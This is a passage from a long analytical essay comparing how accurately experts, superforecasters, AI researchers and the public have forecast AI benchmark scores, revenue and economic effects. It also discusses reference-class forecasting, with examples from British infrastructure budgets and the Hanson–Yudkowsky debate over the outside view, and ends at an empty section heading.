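In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 domain experts and superforecasters for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They forecast answers to 172 questions, on subjects from nuclear weapons to the price of hydrogen, and tried to change one another's minds. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Three of these were about AI's scores on MATH (competition problems for school students), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension on long passages), and another was about when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

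The Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since 2025. Its members include more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, and the institute asks members of the public the same questions. Three LEAP questions concern FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems; LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems; and METR's time horizon. A model's 80 percent time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes four times out of five.

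The last row of the table comes from the December 2024 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. More than 1,000 published AI researchers took part, and Todd gives their median date.

| What people forecast | When | Forecasts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the score AI reached on MATH | 2022 | Experts 21.4%, superforecasters 9.3% | Reached |
| Chance of the score AI reached on MMLU | 2022 | Experts 25%, superforecasters 7.2% | Reached |
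| Chance of the score AI reached on QuALITY | 2022 | Experts 43.5%, superforecasters 20.1% | Reached |
| Chance of an Olympiad gold as early as 2025 | 2022 | Experts 8.6%, superforecasters 2.3% | Gold-level result in July 2025 |
| FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 2025 | Most panelists below 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score at the end of 2026 | Late 2025 | Median expert 14% | 33% soon after the survey closed |
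| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | Spring 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Year AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | December 2024 | AI researchers about 2054 | September 2026 |

Every group underestimated progress, or almost certainly did. The year isn't over, so the result for METR's time horizon isn't final, but in October Todd thought his own forecast of six hours was on track.

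In the 2022 tournament, experts thought the four AI outcomes were between two and four times as likely as superforecasters did. The same rapid improvement in AI models lay behind all four results. If they count as one surprise, the experts' advantage is a factor of between two and four. Treating them as independent would raise it to about 65, because multiplying each group's four probabilities gives about 1 in 500 for the experts and 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters.

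Across all 38 questions, experts forecasting in their own subjects were about as accurate as superforecasters. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about the distance from the middle of a ranking to the bottom 3 percent. Distance from the subject can't fully explain the public's lower score, because most superforecasters were outsiders too. Unlike the public sample, the superforecasters had already shown that they were good at forecasting.

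The error in the programming forecast is smaller than the percentages suggest. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's post noted that the test had 15 problems, and that the best four models had each solved one when the institute asked the question. A forecast of 14 percent therefore meant about two problems by the end of 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 soon solved five, the score the median expert had expected at the end of 2030. Todd gives a figure of 53 percent for the end of 2025, which would be eight problems. The experts' forecasts were still far too low, but on a test this short, an error of a few problems is a large error in percentage terms.

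The time horizon forecasts are harder to excuse. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey that opened on April 20, 2026, when the record time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by December, which implies that the record would double about every seven months. On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

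The experts' longer forecast is stranger, because it implies that progress would become several times slower just after it had sped up. At one doubling every seven months, a horizon of 3.4 hours in December 2026 would pass eight hours around September 2027. The median expert gave an even chance of eight hours by 2030, later than the median superforecaster (2028) but earlier than the median member of the public (2037). People may have had good reasons to expect a slowdown, and medians from separate questions needn't fit together exactly.

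The AI researchers' date for mathematics is the largest miss in the table. They expected the milestone to take about thirty years, but it took less than two. Even Todd, whose forecasts were mostly bolder than other people's, had given it a 7 percent chance of happening by December 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

### A junior group that came close

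Respondents to another survey had less impressive credentials but forecast benchmark results more accurately. Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast AI progress for the website AI Digest, which had recruited most of them through its newsletter and posts on X. The research group Epoch AI helped analyze the results. Seventy-three percent of respondents said they had some professional or academic experience of AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030.

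| What people forecast for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
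| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The benchmark errors go both ways, as expected from a group with little bias. Respondents overestimated scores on SWE-bench, underestimated them on Cybench, and were almost exactly right about RE-Bench and FrontierMath. Some who explained their Cybench forecasts thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because they might attract scrutiny, so part of that error came from misjudging how companies behave rather than what models can do.

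The group also correctly predicted that, of the four tests scored in percentages, OSWorld would show the largest gain and Cybench the next largest. Someone guessing at random would name those two in the right order one time in twelve, so the result is encouraging but not strong evidence.

On FrontierMath, these respondents expected a score of 40 percent by the end of 2025, a bolder forecast than LEAP's panelists made. Todd, who joined the panel that August, forecast 32 percent for the end of 2026, and most panelists were more cautious than he was. The two surveys may have counted scores differently. OpenAI's o3 model had just raised the record from 2 percent to 24, and a panelist who discounted that result would have started from a much lower number. Still, the panel's forecasts were much less accurate, despite its better credentials and eight more months of evidence.

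Perhaps the AI Digest group did well because its members follow AI closely out of interest. People who subscribe to a newsletter about AI progress and volunteer to forecast it probably know the latest scores, which many computer science professors probably don't. The group's enthusiasm may also have happened to match an unusually fast year.

### Todd's ranking of forecasters

Todd's review of the past 18 months found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic about AI progress, while AI experts, superforecasters and the public had expected too little. Of these three groups, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most.

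Todd's ordering of experts and superforecasters fits the 2022 tournament better than it fits his own period. In spring 2026, superforecasters expected slightly longer time horizons than experts did. The institute finds that the two groups usually agree and that experts tend to expect more progress when they differ, so the experts' lead is small. The public's place in the ordering is better supported, although its forecast of METR's time horizon for the end of 2026 was only about half an hour shorter than everyone else's.

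AI researchers may also deserve a lower ranking. They made the worst forecast in the table, on a mathematics question that the superforecasters were not asked in the same form. If they had been, the superforecasters might have said 2060 or 2035.

The institute sends panelists a list of questions every month, and they have to give a forecast for each one. Company leaders choose their own subjects in interviews and speeches, so a leader with no idea how AI will do on LiveCodeBench Pro can avoid mentioning it. Their missed deadlines show that they often expected too much, but nobody can know how accurately they would have predicted AI's scores on Cybench.

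Todd rates *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, among the most accurate forecasts. Its writers weren't at a frontier lab when they published it, though one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI. Two of the writers, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), graded the scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of its pace. They raised this to about 75 percent in July 2026. At that pace, an advance that the scenario placed a year away takes 16 months. The scenario was therefore too early, but its error is small compared with most of those in the table. The error is partly due to the scenario describing the path its writers thought most likely, when their median dates were later.

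Forecasters like Lifland and Kokotajlo are hard to place in an order based on employers, because they work full-time on the question of when AI will reach various abilities, which very few AI researchers have thought much about. If any kind of closeness improves these forecasts, working on that question is more likely to help than working at an AI company.

### Accurate, or only fast?

Todd's ranking has a deeper problem. Suppose lab staff expect a milestone in 2027, academics expect it in 2032 and the public expects it in 2045. The table shows how many years off each group would be for different arrival dates.

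| Milestone arrives in | Lab staff | Academics | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1 year late | 6 years late | 19 years late |
| 2033 | 6 years early | 1 year early | 12 years late |
| 2050 | 23 years early | 18 years early | 5 years early |

When a milestone arrives before anyone expected it, the group that gave the earliest date is the most accurate, whether it knew something or was just excited. Nearly all the AI forecasts that have come due since 2022 were for milestones that arrived early in this way. They show that people closer to AI were less wrong than the public, but the results would be the same if being closer to AI only made people expect things sooner.

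The 2022 tournament included two subjects where progress was disappointing, which make a better test. Participants forecast the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. The experts' median was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Participants also forecast how much carbon dioxide machines would remove directly from the air that year. The experts forecast 0.60 million tonnes and the superforecasters 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. As with AI, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but this time their optimism made them less accurate.

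These two questions suggest that expertise shifted forecasts towards faster progress in general, which helped with AI and hurt with hydrogen. Gains and losses that cancel in this way could partly explain why experts and superforecasters were equally accurate overall. The comparison is fairer than most because the same tournament covered both subjects with the same rules. But two questions are too few to be conclusive, and experts on climate technology may differ from experts on AI. Specialists have also erred the other way about clean energy, as when wind experts expected costs to fall more slowly than they did.

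The AI Digest survey allows a similar check within AI. Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. The two groups were about equally accurate, which suggests that faster forecasts were not better ones in 2025. The later group did slightly better, by a margin that could be chance. A person can expect HLMI late and still expect benchmark scores to rise quickly, if they doubt that high scores mean much. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who differs from Lifland in this way.

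Individual experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament also did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which favors such a rule. But a specialist whose knowledge added a lot should still have been able to improve on it.

### Money, work and growth

Almost everyone underestimated AI companies' revenue. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was about half the actual figure. Part of the error came from the starting value, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024 and was below the true year-end total of about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting value, while actual revenue grew almost fivefold.

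Forecasters at other distances from the work also underestimated AI companies' revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, which predicted faster progress in capabilities than occurred, forecast annualized revenue of only $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Todd may turn out to be an exception, since his median forecast for all the frontier companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which he now thinks might be too high.

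Forecasters also underestimated how much people would use AI at work, though by less. Most of them expected AI to assist with 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7 percent.

Forecasters have not so far underestimated AI's effect on the economy as a whole. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and he finds that there hasn't been one. This is compatible with the surprise about revenue, because a hundred billion dollars is an astonishing amount for two young companies but only about a third of one percent of American GDP.

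The AI Digest respondents made the opposite error about public concern. They expected 2 percent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, more than three times the actual share. People who forecast AI in their spare time presumably worry about it more than the general public does, and they may have assumed that the public would come to share their concern within a year.

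### Growth forecasts that are still open

The most detailed economic forecasts can't be scored until at least 2030. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The AI experts were 27 people from AI companies and 25 who work on AI policy, and the main results combine these two groups. Participants forecast the American economy as they expected it to develop, and then again under a "rapid scenario" in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030.

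| Median forecast | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly GDP growth, 2025–2029 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Yearly GDP growth, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Yearly GDP growth, 2045–2049, rapid scenario | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Share of adults in the labor force, 2050, rapid scenario | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |

The groups' forecasts for the next few years hardly differ. They diverge only when the groups look decades ahead and assume that AI becomes extremely capable. An economy that grows by 5.3 percent a year doubles in about 13 years, while one that grows by 3.5 percent takes about 20. In this rapid scenario, AI experts also expect 8 percent unemployment in 2050, compared with the economists' 6 percent.

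Since everyone makes the same assumption about AI in that scenario, better knowledge of AI can't easily explain the gap. The groups disagree about the economic effects of very capable machines, and on that subject the economists are closer to the work. They mostly justified their modest forecasts by citing electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to show up in productivity. The AI experts may be overlooking those delays, as Tichy's technologists seem to have done, or the economists may be relying on inventions that are too unlike AI.

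Forecasts vary more within each group than between economists and AI experts. The middle half of economists put the probability of a slow scenario, in which AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, at anywhere from 17 to 60 percent. The range among AI experts was almost identical. Whether someone works on AI is therefore a poor predictor of how fast they expect it to improve.

On average, the public gave the rapid scenario an 18 percent chance, more than the economists (14 percent) or the superforecasters (13 percent), although in LEAP the public usually expects the least progress. The design of the question may explain this. Participants had to divide 100 percent among slow, moderate and rapid progress, and someone with no opinion might give each about a third, which would raise the public's average for the rapid scenario.

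LEAP's panelists had answered a similar question, and the average expert gave 23 percent to rapid progress and 28 percent to slow. A reader objected in a comment on *Introducing LEAP* that the summary misreported what people had answered. The objection matters for both surveys because participants judged which scenario would fit best, so their answers aren't the chances of each scenario coming true in full. In the Chicago version, even the slow scenario has AI doing half of all freelance software jobs that take a person a day, and anyone who expected AI to stall still had to choose it.

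The samples are also unusual. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 finished the survey, which took eight hours on average. They adjusted the economists' results for career length and region, but had too few AI experts to adjust theirs.

### Labs and universities

Only interviews clearly separate lab researchers from academics. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 people in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs, four used to work at one, and nine were academics. The others came from elsewhere in the industry and from nonprofits.

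Most of the lab researchers saw a fairly clear path to AI that can do AI research, through steady improvement of existing methods. The academics were more divided, and several thought this would require a conceptual breakthrough. One PhD student doubted that language models could come up with ideas that change a field, partly because even people can't recognize such ideas in advance. But a professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and a lab researcher thought change would be gradual. The four people who had left the labs had mixed views.

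Lab researchers attributed their confidence to experience. A researcher who had since left a lab said that people inside remember what AI was like two and four years earlier, and that the arguments people made then turned out to be false. This experience is an advantage if the remaining obstacles resemble the ones they have already passed, but Minsky's generation could have described the early 1960s the same way.

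Other explanations are just as plausible. People at the labs told Field and colleagues that "deep believers" tend to leave universities to join them, and this self-selection could make a whole field's dates too early. Skeptics added that labs need to impress investors. Academics have incentives too. Several described a culture that rewards criticism, and one said colleagues might treat anyone who raised the subject as "a bit of a crackpot". The interviews were anonymous, which should have made it easier to be frank. But participants also said their colleagues mostly thought as they did, so the seven lab researchers may represent only a few independent opinions.

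The interviews covered 25 people from 182 invitations, chosen partly through personal contacts, so they can't establish how common any view is. The researchers also didn't commit to dates that anyone could check. OpenAI's research intern, announced a year later, fits what the lab researchers expected for the early stages, but it doesn't settle who was right about the breakthrough, because people still direct the intern's work.

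### When the panel expects AGI

LEAP's spring 2026 survey also covered AGI, which the institute defined as a system on the market that outperforms a professional in the top 10 percent at 90 percent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost up to five times as much as the professional. Experts and superforecasters both gave a median 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

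These dates make the forecasts look earlier than they are, because they leave out the 20 percent chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. The experts placed half of the remaining 80 percent by 2050 and three-quarters of it by 2065, which gives a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050 and a 60 percent chance by 2065. The chance therefore reaches 50 percent around 2057.

In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, AI researchers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. HLMI is harder to reach than the panel's AGI, since it includes physical work and must be cheaper than human labor, so the researchers seem to expect faster progress than the panel does. This fits the idea that people closer to the work are more optimistic, because the panel also includes economists and policy specialists. But the panel was forecasting when most of its own members would agree that AGI exists, which could be years after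 it is built, and the survey's dates shift by decades depending on how the question is worded.

Superforecasters, who are further from the work, gave dates three years earlier than the experts did. That gap is hard to treat as a real disagreement, because the median expert's dates for a 25 and a 75 percent chance are 26 years apart.

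## Correcting a forecast with a reference class

If a builder's last twenty jobs each took about a third longer than promised, a customer can add a third to the next estimate without knowing why the jobs run late. Kahneman and Tversky recommended this kind of correction in 1977, before anyone had tested it. Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of planning, later turned it into a procedure for road and railway projects. The method, known as reference-class forecasting, therefore has a track record in construction but not yet in AI.

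### Raising the estimate for a road

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, describes how to correct a forecast with a reference class. The planner first collects a class of finished projects similar to the new one. The class must be large enough for meaningful statistics but narrow enough for a fair comparison. For British road planning, Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi used 172 completed roads.

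The planner then calculates how far each project's final cost exceeded the estimate at the time of the decision to build, and ranks the overruns from smallest to largest. Of the 172 roads, 40 percent overran by 10 percent or less, and 80 percent overran by 32 percent or less.

Next, the funder decides how much risk of going over budget to accept. A funder who accepts a 20 percent risk needs a budget that would have been enough for 80 percent of the past roads, so the planner raises the estimate by 32 percent. Flyvbjerg calls this increase an uplift. The table applies his uplifts to his example of a £100 million road and to the example of a £4 billion railway from *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013).

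| Accepted risk of overrun | Road uplift | Budget for a £100 million road | Rail uplift | Budget for a £4 billion railway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | £115 million | 40% | £5.6 billion |
| 20% | 32% | £132 million | 57% | £6.3 billion |
| 10% | 45% | £145 million | 68% | £6.7 billion |

Planners often say their project is safer than the others, but Flyvbjerg allows a smaller uplift only if they have evidence that they estimate costs significantly better than their colleagues did. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) likewise says that any reduction in the uplift should pass a "critical test of objectivity".

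The first recorded use of the uplifts was for a tram line in Edinburgh in October 2004. Its promoters estimated a cost of £255 million and added 25 percent for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. The engineering firm Ove Arup, reviewing the plan for the Scottish Parliament, calculated that the line needed £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80 percent chance. Arup thought even these figures were probably low, because the uplifts came from estimates that planners had made when they were ready to build. The tram line was at a much earlier stage, when estimates are usually worse. The Department for Transport's *Peer review of optimism bias research report* assesses later research for the British government that compared final results with the estimates at several stages of approval.

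For investors with many projects, Flyvbjerg recommends the uplift that leaves a 50 percent chance of overrun, because savings on some projects can pay for overruns on others. On his figures, the savings wouldn't quite be enough. That uplift is 15 percent for roads, but roads overran by 20.4 percent on average. A hundred roads estimated at £100 million each would therefore cost about £12 billion, while their budgets would total £11.5 billion. The average overrun is higher than the median because a few overruns are very large, as is also true for software.

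### British budgets before and after

Britain's Treasury made reference-class forecasting compulsory for large public projects in 2003. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, compared cost overruns before and after the change. A Treasury review of 50 earlier projects had found an average overrun of 38 percent. The average was 5 percent for 39 large transport projects approved after 2003 and finished before 2019. The government aimed for half the projects to stay within budget, and 62 percent did. In the United States, where planners used a different method and aimed for 70 percent, only 53 percent of 68 projects stayed within budget.

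The fall from 38 to 5 percent overstates how well the procedure worked, because the earlier projects included buildings and computer systems, while 35 of the 39 later ones were roads, which tend to overrun less. A fairer comparison is between roads and roads. Flyvbjerg's roads overran by 20.4 percent on average. If planners had raised every estimate by 15 percent, the average overrun would have been 4.7 percent, the same as for Park's British roads. The match is partly luck, since Flyvbjerg's roads came from several countries, but it suggests that the budgets became more accurate mostly because they were bigger.

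Correcting the budgets with a reference class removed their bias, as intended, which is useful, but it did little to make individual budgets more accurate. The British projects Park studied ranged from 58 percent under budget to 176 percent over. The students with the computer tutorial also lost their bias without becoming more accurate.

The American comparison is also weaker than it looks. After Park adjusted the British budgets to the American level of risk, the difference in average overruns was statistically significant for all projects together but not for roads alone. The study left out canceled projects and cost increases during planning, when much of the cost growth happens.

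Flyvbjerg concedes that bigger budgets may also lead contractors to spend the reserve because it is there, which would make estimates look more accurate but roads more expensive. Park mentions that planners may make their estimates even more optimistic if they know someone will raise them.

*The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* (Themsen, 2019) followed Denmark's railway signaling program, for which parliament granted 23.6 billion kroner in 2009 on the basis of a reference-class forecast. Managers later announced that they would spend the whole reserve of 4.3 billion kroner, finish at least nine years late and deliver less than planned. Themsen concludes that the procedure doesn't make estimates more accurate. One project can't establish that, because the procedure allows for some projects to exceed their budgets. But the case does show that a project can have a careful cost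 forecast and still finish years late. Park notes that Britain's transport department applied the method only to costs, so the best-documented results concern money, while most arguments about AI are about dates.

Evidence from other fields is mostly favorable. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 studies. In one, the procedure improved cost forecasts for 420 buildings in Turkey. Another found that it was the most accurate method early in a project, but that statistical models did better once the design was finished. A study of Icelandic transport projects found no clear reason to adopt it, because the existing estimates were already fairly good and left little bias to correct.

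Other critics dispute Flyvbjerg's explanation of why projects overrun. *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era* (Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, 2018) accuses him and his co-authors of forcing a false choice between error and lying. *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era* (Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui, 2019) argues that the evidence for the planning fallacy in transport comes from flawed methods. The critics may be right about the causes, but an uplift doesn't depend on what the causes are. If roads overrun because the ground is unpredictable, the next road will probably overrun too. The criticism of the data is more serious, because an uplift is only as accurate as the overrun data used to calculate it.

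The cause does matter when planners understate costs on purpose. Flyvbjerg thinks they will then resist the procedure, because a city that gives an honest estimate will lose money to cities that don't. Kahneman told Park that the procedure can still work if an independent body checks the estimates. These views are compatible. Arup's review of the Edinburgh tram is a good example of an independent check.

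### Hanson's question

There are no completed examples of human-level AI to use as a reference class, so the economist Robin Hanson, who had worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, tried using the field's past progress instead. At a 2012 conference on uncertainty in AI, he asked a few people with twenty years in the field how much of the distance to human-level ability it had covered in that time. *AI Progress Estimate* reports that they roughly agreed with his guess of 5 to 10 percent and with his impression that progress had not noticeably sped up.

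If the field covers 5 percent of the distance to human-level AI in twenty years, the whole distance takes 400 years at that rate, and 380 remain. If it covers 10 percent, 180 remain. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries.

He went on asking researchers he met until 2017. The last column of the table extends some of their answers in a straight line.

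| Researcher | Subfield | Progress in 20 years | Years left at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | 0 |
| Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | 80 |
| Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | 180 |
| Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | 380 |
| Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Less than 1% | More than 1,980 |

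Hanson asked about each subfield as people had conceived of it twenty years earlier. This was a sensible precaution, because anyone looking back can define a field around whatever succeeded.

### Decades or centuries

In other surveys, researchers asked directly for a date usually said that human-level AI was thirty or forty years away. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, listed nine possible reasons for the gap. The direct question might invite the inside view, which is usually optimistic, while Hanson's question makes people look at past progress. Hanson had also asked very few people, in conversation, and their answers agreed with his own. He may have found slow subfields, or people may not have liked to contradict him. Researchers might also expect a few fast subfields to produce human-level AI without the others, or have reasons to expect progress to speed up.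 One or both of the questions might also be too hard to answer meaningfully.

Grace suggested asking more people, and the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI included a version of Hanson's question. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* extends both sets of answers in a straight line, on the assumption that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level.

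| Who answered | Answers | Median wait from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's researchers | About 15 | 372 years |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in their subfield | 8 | 142 years |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years | 38 | 86 years |
| 2016 survey, less than 10 years | 69 | 24 years |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 years |

The median for all respondents works out at 2056, the same as when the survey asked directly how many years it would take to reach an even chance of HLMI. This counts against the first of Grace's explanations, because asking about the past gave no later a date than asking about the future. Most of the original gap seems to have come from Hanson's choice of respondents.

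The veterans may have given longer waits because most of the progress was recent. Someone who started in 2010 had seen mainly fast years, while someone who started in 1990 had to average them with slow ones. In the 2016 survey, 67 percent of respondents said progress in their subfield was accelerating, compared with four of the nine people who gave Hanson an answer on this. AI Impacts also allows that newcomers may overrate the progress they have seen. With only eight answers from veterans, it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

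Another of Grace's explanations is that people may mean different things by acceleration. Suppose a field's ability starts at 1, grows tenfold every twenty years, and has to reach 181 to match people. After twenty years it stands at 10, having covered 9 of the 180 points, or 5 percent. Extrapolating in a straight line gives another 380 years, but at the same growth rate the field will get there in about 25. A researcher who thinks in terms of growth rates could truthfully tell Hanson that there had been no acceleration, and Hanson's estimate would still be more than three centuries too long.

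### How the extrapolation has fared

Cardie answered in 2013. At one percentage point a year, natural language processing would by now have covered about a third of the distance to human ability. That is much too low, since language models hold conversations, translate, summarize and write on request. Mitchell's 5 percent implies that analogical reasoning has covered less than 9 percent of the distance. Yet language models can solve most puzzles of the kind she used to study analogy, such as what "ijk" should become if "abc" becomes "abd". Progress in robotics has been less dramatic, and the slow estimates look less wrong there.

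The forecast's weak point was its assumption of a constant rate of progress. Between 1992 and 2012, the computing power available to AI researchers grew roughly a thousandfold. Extending that growth over 372 years would repeat it more than 18 times and multiply computing power by about 10⁵⁶, which no physical computer could supply. To defend the forecast, one would have to argue that computing power matters little to progress, but it has mattered a great deal since 2012.

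None of this refutes Hanson's conclusion, because HLMI hasn't arrived and the century he predicted doesn't end until 2112. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he again put AI at least a century away. But the subfield estimates no longer give much reason to agree with him.

### One forecast and two classes

Suppose a team leader at an AI laboratory predicts that in four years the team will have built a system that can run research projects unaided. Someone could correct this forecast with either of the reference classes below. The sizes of the multipliers are illustrative, but their directions match the record, since software projects usually overrun and experts have recently underestimated how fast benchmark scores would rise.

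| Reference class | Illustrative multiplier | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Software projects | 1.3 | 5.2 years |
| Recent expert forecasts of AI benchmarks | 0.5 | 2 years |

The forecast belongs in both classes, because the system is both a software project and an advance in AI. More data about either class wouldn't settle which one to use, a difficulty that philosophers and statisticians call the reference-class problem. Averaging the two answers gives 3.6 years, which is close to the original forecast but no more trustworthy than either answer.

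The better class is the one whose forecasts went wrong for reasons that also apply to the new case. If the team has a fixed plan and headcount, its forecast resembles other software schedules. If it is waiting for the whole field to produce stronger models, the benchmark forecasts are a closer match. The size of the class matters too. Surveys of software projects go back decades, whereas the benchmark forecasts cover only a few years of unusually fast progress.

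Flyvbjerg acknowledges that the right class is harder to choose for new and unfamiliar technologies, and that the outside view can miss unprecedented outcomes. He recommends the outside view most strongly for projects that are new to the people doing them but use well-known technology, such as a city's first metro.

### The argument over the outside view

In an October 2005 mailing-list exchange with Hanson, Yudkowsky denied that there was any outside view of when AI will arrive (*Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, 2005). He wrote that an outside view needs past cases that are almost interchangeable with the new one, as other curriculum projects were with Kahneman's. Hanson thought looser comparisons could be useful. He suggested collecting predictions of events that forecasters had called unlike anything before, and counting how many came true and how long they took. Yudkowsky asked why one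 shouldn't instead use predictions by people whose names end in N, and objected that anyone who proposes such a class already has a good idea of what it will show.

Yudkowsky later developed the objection in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. He argues that a student who usually finishes essays one day before the deadline will probably do so again, because the new essay is much like the earlier ones, but that self-improving AI has no comparable set of past cases. One writer had classed it with beliefs in a coming new world, which supposedly have never come true. Hanson grouped it with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which brought much faster growth. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose, he would pick the origin of life and the beginning of human design. Each choice supports the conclusion its author already favored, and Yudkowsky calls the exchange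 "reference class tennis".

Hanson prefers the outside view, but in *Parsing The Parable* he says that both views are valuable. He adds that uncertainty weakens the inside view too, since someone reasoning from the details must still choose which ones matter. He has also warned that people overuse the inside view because it lets them show off what they know, and that they justify this by calling their own case an exception.

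On when HLMI will arrive, Yudkowsky has the stronger argument, because there are no finished cases and people can easily find a class that suits them. But his objection doesn't make anyone's detailed story about AI more reliable, and he offered only weak, vague predictions. Hanson's warning is most useful for projects, where planners say "this time is different" and then finish late.

Kokotajlo (2021) proposes dropping the term "outside view" in *Taboo "Outside View"*. He complains that people use it for extending a trend, trusting a crowd, averaging several methods, and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction, among other things. He guesses that only about a fifth of uses involve a reference class. The other methods may be good, but experiments on reference classes aren't evidence for them.

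This complaint applies to Hanson's subfield estimates. Hanson called the calculation an outside view, but it extends a trend in one unfinished case without comparing that case to any finished ones, so its poor performance is little evidence against Flyvbjerg's procedure. The complaint also applies to anyone who adds ten years to a forecast because AI researchers are optimistic. Kokotajlo points out that people who do this choose the size of the correction by intuition and often forget biases in the other direction.

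One reader replied that people misuse many good words, and that asking what someone means by "outside view" is enough. Kokotajlo called this version sensible but stood by his own.

As a reference class, past AI forecasts give less support than many people claim to the view that today's forecasts are too early. Those people argue that AI has disappointed over and over, but Muehlhauser found less repetition than their argument needs. He places the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that make decisions in one narrow area, and researchers who remembered the first disappointment warned against a second. AI researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" at a panel in 1984, while investment was still growing.

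The individual forecasts are also less independent than they look. Of the 65 in the collection Muehlhauser examined, 5 came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists and 23 from one series of interviews. Several failed forecasts can come from the same person. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would surpass people in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994. Muehlhauser draws no strong conclusions from the pattern of these forecasts, which seems right. They justify some caution about enthusiasts, but they aren't enough to calculate a multiplier for correcting new forecasts.

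### Which AI forecasts it suits

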